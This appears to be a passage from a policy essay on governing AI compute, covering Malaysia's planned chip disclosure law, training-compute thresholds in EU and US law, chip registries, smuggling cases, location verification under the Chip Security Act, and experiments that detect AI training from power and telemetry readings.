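On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a report by Bernama, the national news agency, that the government will make this a legal requirement, but *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports only that Malaysia is considering a law.

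Later statements support the firmer version, though the duty does not yet exist. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the minister limited the declaration to chips subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027 if the government approves it.

Malaysia currently knows very little about its chips. It does not require a licence to import them, and data centres do not have to name their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send US AI chips out of the country. But a record of exports cannot show how many chips should still be there:

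chips in the country = chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

The new declarations would supply the first figure on the right, but only for chips that arrive after the law takes effect, unless data centres must also declare the chips they already have. In the meantime, the minister has asked the US for a list of Nvidia's customers. He told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

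The government must also decide who should make the declaration. Many data centres provide only space and power to tenants who bring their own chips. According to Bernama, the minister said that some tenants had imported chips and then re-exported them. If only data centre operators have to report, their declarations may be inaccurate, because they may not know what their tenants have installed and electricity use gives only a rough idea. It would be better to require importers to declare the chips and operators to confirm that they arrived.

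The minister has not suggested that a holder's purpose would change the duty to declare chips. The planned requirements also cover customer information, which the ministry expects to collect on an ongoing basis. This information matters more than the number of chips for compliance with the US rule.

### Laws that count training runs

The EU, California and New York regulate the developers of powerful AI models, so their thresholds are based on the operations used to train a model, not the chips someone holds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The two states' laws start at 10^26. Ostrin could pass these thresholds with rented chips, while Northmere could own ten times as many and have nothing to report because it trains no models. Measuring training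 makes sense for laws about the dangers of models, since a developer should know how much computing it used and a company that rents out chips may not. But regulators get little warning of a hardware build-up, because a company can accumulate chips for years before it starts a training run large enough to pass a threshold. The reason for holding the chips is irrelevant under all three laws, though the EU exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

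### Proposals for chip registries

The US has no general registry that records large holdings of AI chips regardless of who holds them or what they are for. In the registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed in 2024, chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of chips, and each chip could carry a unique identifier.

Starting with the chipmakers helps because a few companies design most AI chips and already know their first buyers. Tracking the chips after the first sale is harder. Northmere's purchase of 40,000 chips could be one entry in a registry that records batches, but a registry that tracks each chip would need 40,000 entries and an update whenever a chip changed hands. Batch records would be enough to show which holders are large, and individual records are worth the extra work mainly for catching smugglers.

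The alternative is for owners to report what they hold, as the 2024 draft proposed. Its cost estimate gives a rough idea of the paperwork. BIS expected all the new filers together to spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. If there were fifteen of them:

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours each

A registry with a lower threshold and 500 holders would then take about 167,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to about eighty full-time employees. The actual figure should be much lower, because the 2024 estimate included time for detailed questions about models and their security. Either way, the labor cost would be small compared with what the holders spend on chips.

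Leaks are a more serious risk. A complete registry would show competitors who was expanding and show thieves or foreign armed forces where the most valuable machines were, so any public version should leave out site addresses.

A registry in one country would also miss smuggled chips and chips that holders keep abroad. If the disclosure rules were burdensome, some buyers might move their clusters to countries without them. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common reporting form, which would let them compare, for example, Malaysia's import figures with the deliveries that US suppliers report.

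A registry of owners would still list Northmere but not its tenant, Ostrin. A better design would require the owner to report the location and power of each large cluster and name every tenant that leases more than a set share of it. Each tenant would report the total it leases from all owners, so that a large user could not stay hidden by leasing from several of them.

These duties would apply regardless of anyone's purpose. A lighter tier could excuse landlords from questions about models they do not train, but they should still have to report the cluster itself, since often only the landlord knows exactly what is in the building.

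## Can a declared use of computing power be checked?

A regulator can already check parts of a declaration. Sales records show who bought the chips, and new tools can show roughly where the chips are. Working out what an uncooperative owner runs on them is much harder. In experiments, researchers have recognised AI training with 97% to 98% accuracy, but only on machines with eight chips or fewer. The more widely tested method also relies on readings that the owner could forge.

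No law in force lets a holder of compute declare itself passive, so the three kinds of passivity described below are analogies with share law.

### What could "passive" mean for compute?

Northmere could declare that it rents out its chips and does not choose the work. The declaration would be false if Northmere told Ostrin what to train, kept some chips for its own models, or rented them to a company it controlled. A right to take the chips back at short notice should also count against the declaration, as a right to acquire shares within 60 days counts as owning them. If Northmere could end the lease with a day's notice, it could be running its own models within a week, but under a firm three-year lease it would have to wait or break the contract.

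A landlord's declaration is the easiest to check, because an official can read the lease. But it reveals little about how the chips are used, since Northmere can be entirely passive whatever Ostrin does with them. US export law also gives passive landlords little protection. Mondaq (2026), a guide written before the November rule, warns that data centres that only house their tenants' servers may be liable if restricted chips or customers are in the building, even through a subtenant. Most violations do not require intent, and the civil penalty can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater.

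An owner could instead declare "ordinary commercial use", but that would rule out very little. Training a very powerful model to sell access to it is a commercial use, and for a large AI developer it is an ordinary one. To make the declaration meaningful, a regulator would have to list the uses it wanted to exclude, such as military work. The owner could also change the use within minutes by starting a different program.

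A promise not to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, is more useful because a regulator can attach a number to it. Suppose Northmere promises not to use its 40,000 H100s for any training run above 10^26 operations. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, a run of that size would take about a month:

40,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^19) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

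Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time, though the usual delays would lengthen it. Northmere could therefore start the run in minutes but would need weeks to break its promise. A regulator that checked every two weeks would have at least one chance to catch the run, while one that checked every quarter could miss it.

A promise about training may still cover the wrong activity, because developers can make a finished model more capable without further training by giving it more computing time for each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, explains that regulation focused on training because that was once how developers created capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference (running a finished model) may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

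The promise should also cover all the computing power the company uses, not just its own chips. Otherwise Northmere could keep its promise about its own 40,000 chips and still train a frontier model on rented ones.

### How a build-up can escape notice

Most records of compute cover one seller, one site or one customer, so it is hard to total a holding spread across several. A group that buys through subsidiaries looks like several medium-sized customers unless sellers trace each one to its parent. A company that rents from several cloud providers is just as hard to spot, because each provider knows only what it supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating many apparently separate cloud customers and splitting one job among them.

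Intermediaries make the buyer harder to identify. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country, relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

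A holder can also describe its plans truthfully when the chips arrive and abandon them later. Companies have ordinary reasons to use subsidiaries, rent capacity and change their plans, so none of these is evidence of concealment by itself.

Two criminal cases concern alleged deception about who would receive AI servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, as Fortune (2026) reports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Days later, senators asked the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider export licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

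The other case is in Singapore, where police announced in July 2026 that three companies in the Aperia Group would face fraud charges. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that the charges accuse Aperia officers of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. If the charges are right, three large manufacturers accepted a false declaration.

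Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, is under criminal investigation in the US but has not been convicted. The Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in their joint statement, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

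Press reports make two allegations about Megaspeed. One is that chips physically reached China. The other, from a New York Times report summarised by Cherney, is that Megaspeed sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Remote service involves no smuggling, and checks on the chips' location would not reveal it.

### Customer records

Six kinds of evidence could help a regulator test a declared use. Each covers a different part of the question:

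| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot show | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Who rents the chips and who owns that customer | What the customer runs | The data centre's customer list |
| Sales records | How many chips a company bought, and when | Resale and use | Order sizes and business relationships |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it remotely, and for what | Where the owner keeps its machines |
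| Power and satellite data | The rough size of a site | Which tenant uses it | The site's size and growth |
| Inspection | Which chips are present that day | What they did before the visit | Equipment, layout and perhaps tenants |
| Workload classification | Whether a chip is probably training a model | The purpose of the training | Possibly details of the model |

The November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers responsible for much of the checking. Before shipping advanced chips to a data centre abroad, a supplier should obtain records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks.

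Lawyers differ on what follows when a data centre refuses to give a supplier enough information or is "unable to provide" it. WilmerHale says the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the same reading, but National Law Review calls the missing information a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On the stricter reading, a supplier that ships without a licence cannot plead ignorance, whereas on the milder one it might be able to fill the gap from other sources, such as company registers. A careful supplier would hold back the chips in either case.

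This is a sensible way to deal with secrecy, because the government does not have to prove what happens inside an uncooperative data centre. It works best on data centres that want more chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule depends on what a supplier knows at the time of the transaction. An operator that already has all the chips it needs therefore loses less by ignoring a supplier's questions. BIS can still pursue that operator for an unauthorised change of use. It can also notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular items, which lets it act on a suspicion about one data centre.

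Customer records are only as reliable as the answers in them, and the Aperia charges concern this kind of answer. Counting exposed lies would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lies remain hidden.

The rule can also expose trade secrets. A data centre may have to reveal its customers to a supplier, such as Nvidia, that might invest in its competitors. An independent auditor could prevent this by examining the customer list and telling the supplier only whether the data centre passed.

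### Supplier sales records

Sales records are harder for a buyer to falsify because the seller keeps them. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

Even accurate records can mislead if they treat each subsidiary as a separate customer. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the shipments don't show that Nvidia ignored its own list, but they still show why banning one company name is not enough. The monthly reports on deliveries to five countries avoid this problem by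 identifying each party's ultimate parent.

Since sales records stop at delivery, they are most useful as a list to compare with the chips that an owner can actually produce.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to make the journey twice:

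5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

A quick enough reply to a signal sent from Kuala Lumpur would rule out the chip being in mainland China, but not in Singapore. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its secret key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because an ordinary network fault can also cause it.

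The check does not show who is using the chips. If Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia did serve customers in China, they would have passed the check as long as they stayed in Malaysia.

Nvidia has developed software of this kind, which TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described before its release as an optional program that customers would install themselves. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its tool, Fleet Intelligence, and would visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and about 100,000 H100s in a single cluster would have made it reportable under the abandoned 2024 proposal.

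The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March and that congressional leaders have now agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

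The Act's text accepts site inspections and sworn company statements as alternatives to a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. If the final version still accepts sworn statements, an owner could support one declaration with another. Signals would be harder to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that they would be the cheapest option.

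The US chip industry opposes the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA (2026)). That objection has weakened now that Nvidia plans to require its own location tool at some sites. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, also says Nvidia representatives told him privately they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

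The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location features could create new weaknesses in the chips, and China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies building. Security specialists quoted by TRT World think developers can build location checks without compromising the chips or customers' confidentiality. The risk depends largely on what the feature can do. The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That would give officials a way to stop misuse, but an attacker who took over the licensing system could do much more damage.

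### Power, satellites and inspection

Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's size. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts and a B200 at up to 1,000, so chips that draw 28 megawatts could be either of these:

28,000,000 ÷ 700 = 40,000 H100s, or about 633 million TPP

28,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 28,000 B200s, or about 1,008 million TPP

The electricity use is the same, but the B200s have 59% more computing power. A real site also uses electricity for cooling and other equipment, which widens the range.

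Changes in electricity use over time can help identify the type of computing work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. But a meter for a whole building would combine the electricity use of all its tenants, so this method would work best where one company uses the entire site.

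Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power connections. They could help a regulator find an undeclared data centre or date an expansion without access to a customer's code or data, but they reveal nothing about the chips inside or who rents them.

Inspectors can count the chips, and they don't have to count all of them. Suppose records say that Northmere has 40,000 chips, but it has secretly sold 400 of them, or 1%. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

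1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

With a sample of 100, the chance falls to 63%. The inspector should check the chips' identities electronically, since smugglers relabel hardware. The inspector must also choose the sample, because Northmere would avoid showing the gaps.

US and Singapore officials inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025, but they have not published enough for outsiders to judge what the inspection established. Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026). A private audit exposes fewer trade secrets to officials than a government inspection does, but it is weaker evidence because the owner chooses and pays the auditor. More government inspections would need more staff, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

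An inspection also has to happen at the right time. An official can find every chip in place without learning that the owner used them for a forbidden training run the previous month.

### Telling training from other work

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a monitor can recognise training without reading code or data. Both relied on physical differences between training and inference. During training, a chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate how the model's internal numbers (its weights) should change, and updates them. Inference uses only the forward step. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy to process the same amount of text.

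Rahman and Tajdari recorded readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, then used them to build a program that recognises AI training. The program was right 98.2% of the time on 30-second stretches from runs that were not used to build it. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

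That false-alarm rate would cause trouble in practice. More than 60% of the runs in the experiment were training, but forbidden training should be rare. Suppose it makes up 1% of the work in a data centre that otherwise does only inference. Out of 10,000 stretches:

100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 correct alarms

9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 false alarms

About three alarms in four would be false. A monitor could remove random errors by ignoring alarms that did not last for hours. This would not help with an innocent program that always resembles training, so officials would still need a way to clear honest users.

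Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to disguise training from their own classifier. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% against types of disguise that were new to it, and 92.2% when they included attacks designed with knowledge of how it worked. In the hardest case, it detected only 43% of the training. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised work spread across several chips, partly because communication between the chips left additional clues. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the experiment tested no machine with more than eight.

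The bigger weakness is that whoever controls a machine's software can replace its readings with ones recorded during innocent work. A cloud tenant normally lacks that control, so Northmere could use this method to monitor Ostrin today. But a regulator could not rely on it to monitor Northmere without tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel for sending them, and protection for the monitoring software.

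Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 to avoid relying on the owner's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

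They also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. When the classifier learned from three kinds and was tested on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the training for every kind but one. It detected only 48% to 88% when small updates to a model were mixed with ordinary inference. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is little evidence of how well the method would detect a new one.

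Disguising the training slowed it by 28.1% to 69.3%. The experiment did not test a large cluster, but if the same losses applied to one, Northmere's 29-day run would take between 41 and 95 days. A regulator would then have more time to notice the run, and the cheating might become too expensive to be worthwhile.

The probe needs physical access to the machine and probably continuous monitoring on site. It could also expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals. Their own results suggest that a regulator could use a much slower probe, which should reveal less about the model. Their probe took 10 million measurements a second, but accuracy barely changed when they kept only one in every 256.

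Neither experiment tested whether a classifier can tell frontier training from a student's adaptation of a small model. A regulator checking a promise about frontier models would also need to measure the size of the training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes on-chip meters that count computational activity. It also suggests looking for large numbers of chips, steady use near their maximum speed, and the communication patterns typical of large training runs.

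*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against using numerical precision to tell training from inference, because developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. It considers repeated changes to the weights in a chip's memory a more promising sign of training, and estimates that a way to monitor them would take less than three years to develop.

These methods work best when the owner cooperates. *Beyond Training* finds that commercial cloud platforms already have many of the tools needed to monitor AI in use, but they cover capable, uncooperative operators poorly. A regulator could reasonably use workload classification now to decide which sites to inspect, but it should not treat the presence or absence of an alarm as proof of whether an owner kept its promise.

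### How compute differs from shares

Calder could plan a takeover of Northmere for months without leaving any physical trace, but a frontier training run uses a great deal of electricity for weeks. To show that an owner broke a promise not to carry out such a run, a regulator needs to prove only that the run happened, not what the owner intended when it made the promise.

An owner can change what its chips do without buying, selling or moving anything, so rules triggered by sales and deliveries will miss the change. Much of the evidence may also disappear once the program stops running. A modest first step would be to require any large holder that wants lighter treatment to keep records of how it uses its chips. Eventually, the chips should sign these records electronically so that the owner cannot rewrite them.

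Discovering a false declaration late is also a bigger problem for compute than for shares. A court can take away a shareholder's votes after a false declaration, but a trained model still exists after its developer has paid a fine, and the developer may have copied it to other machines. A regulator that wants to stop a frontier training run therefore has to detect it before it finishes.
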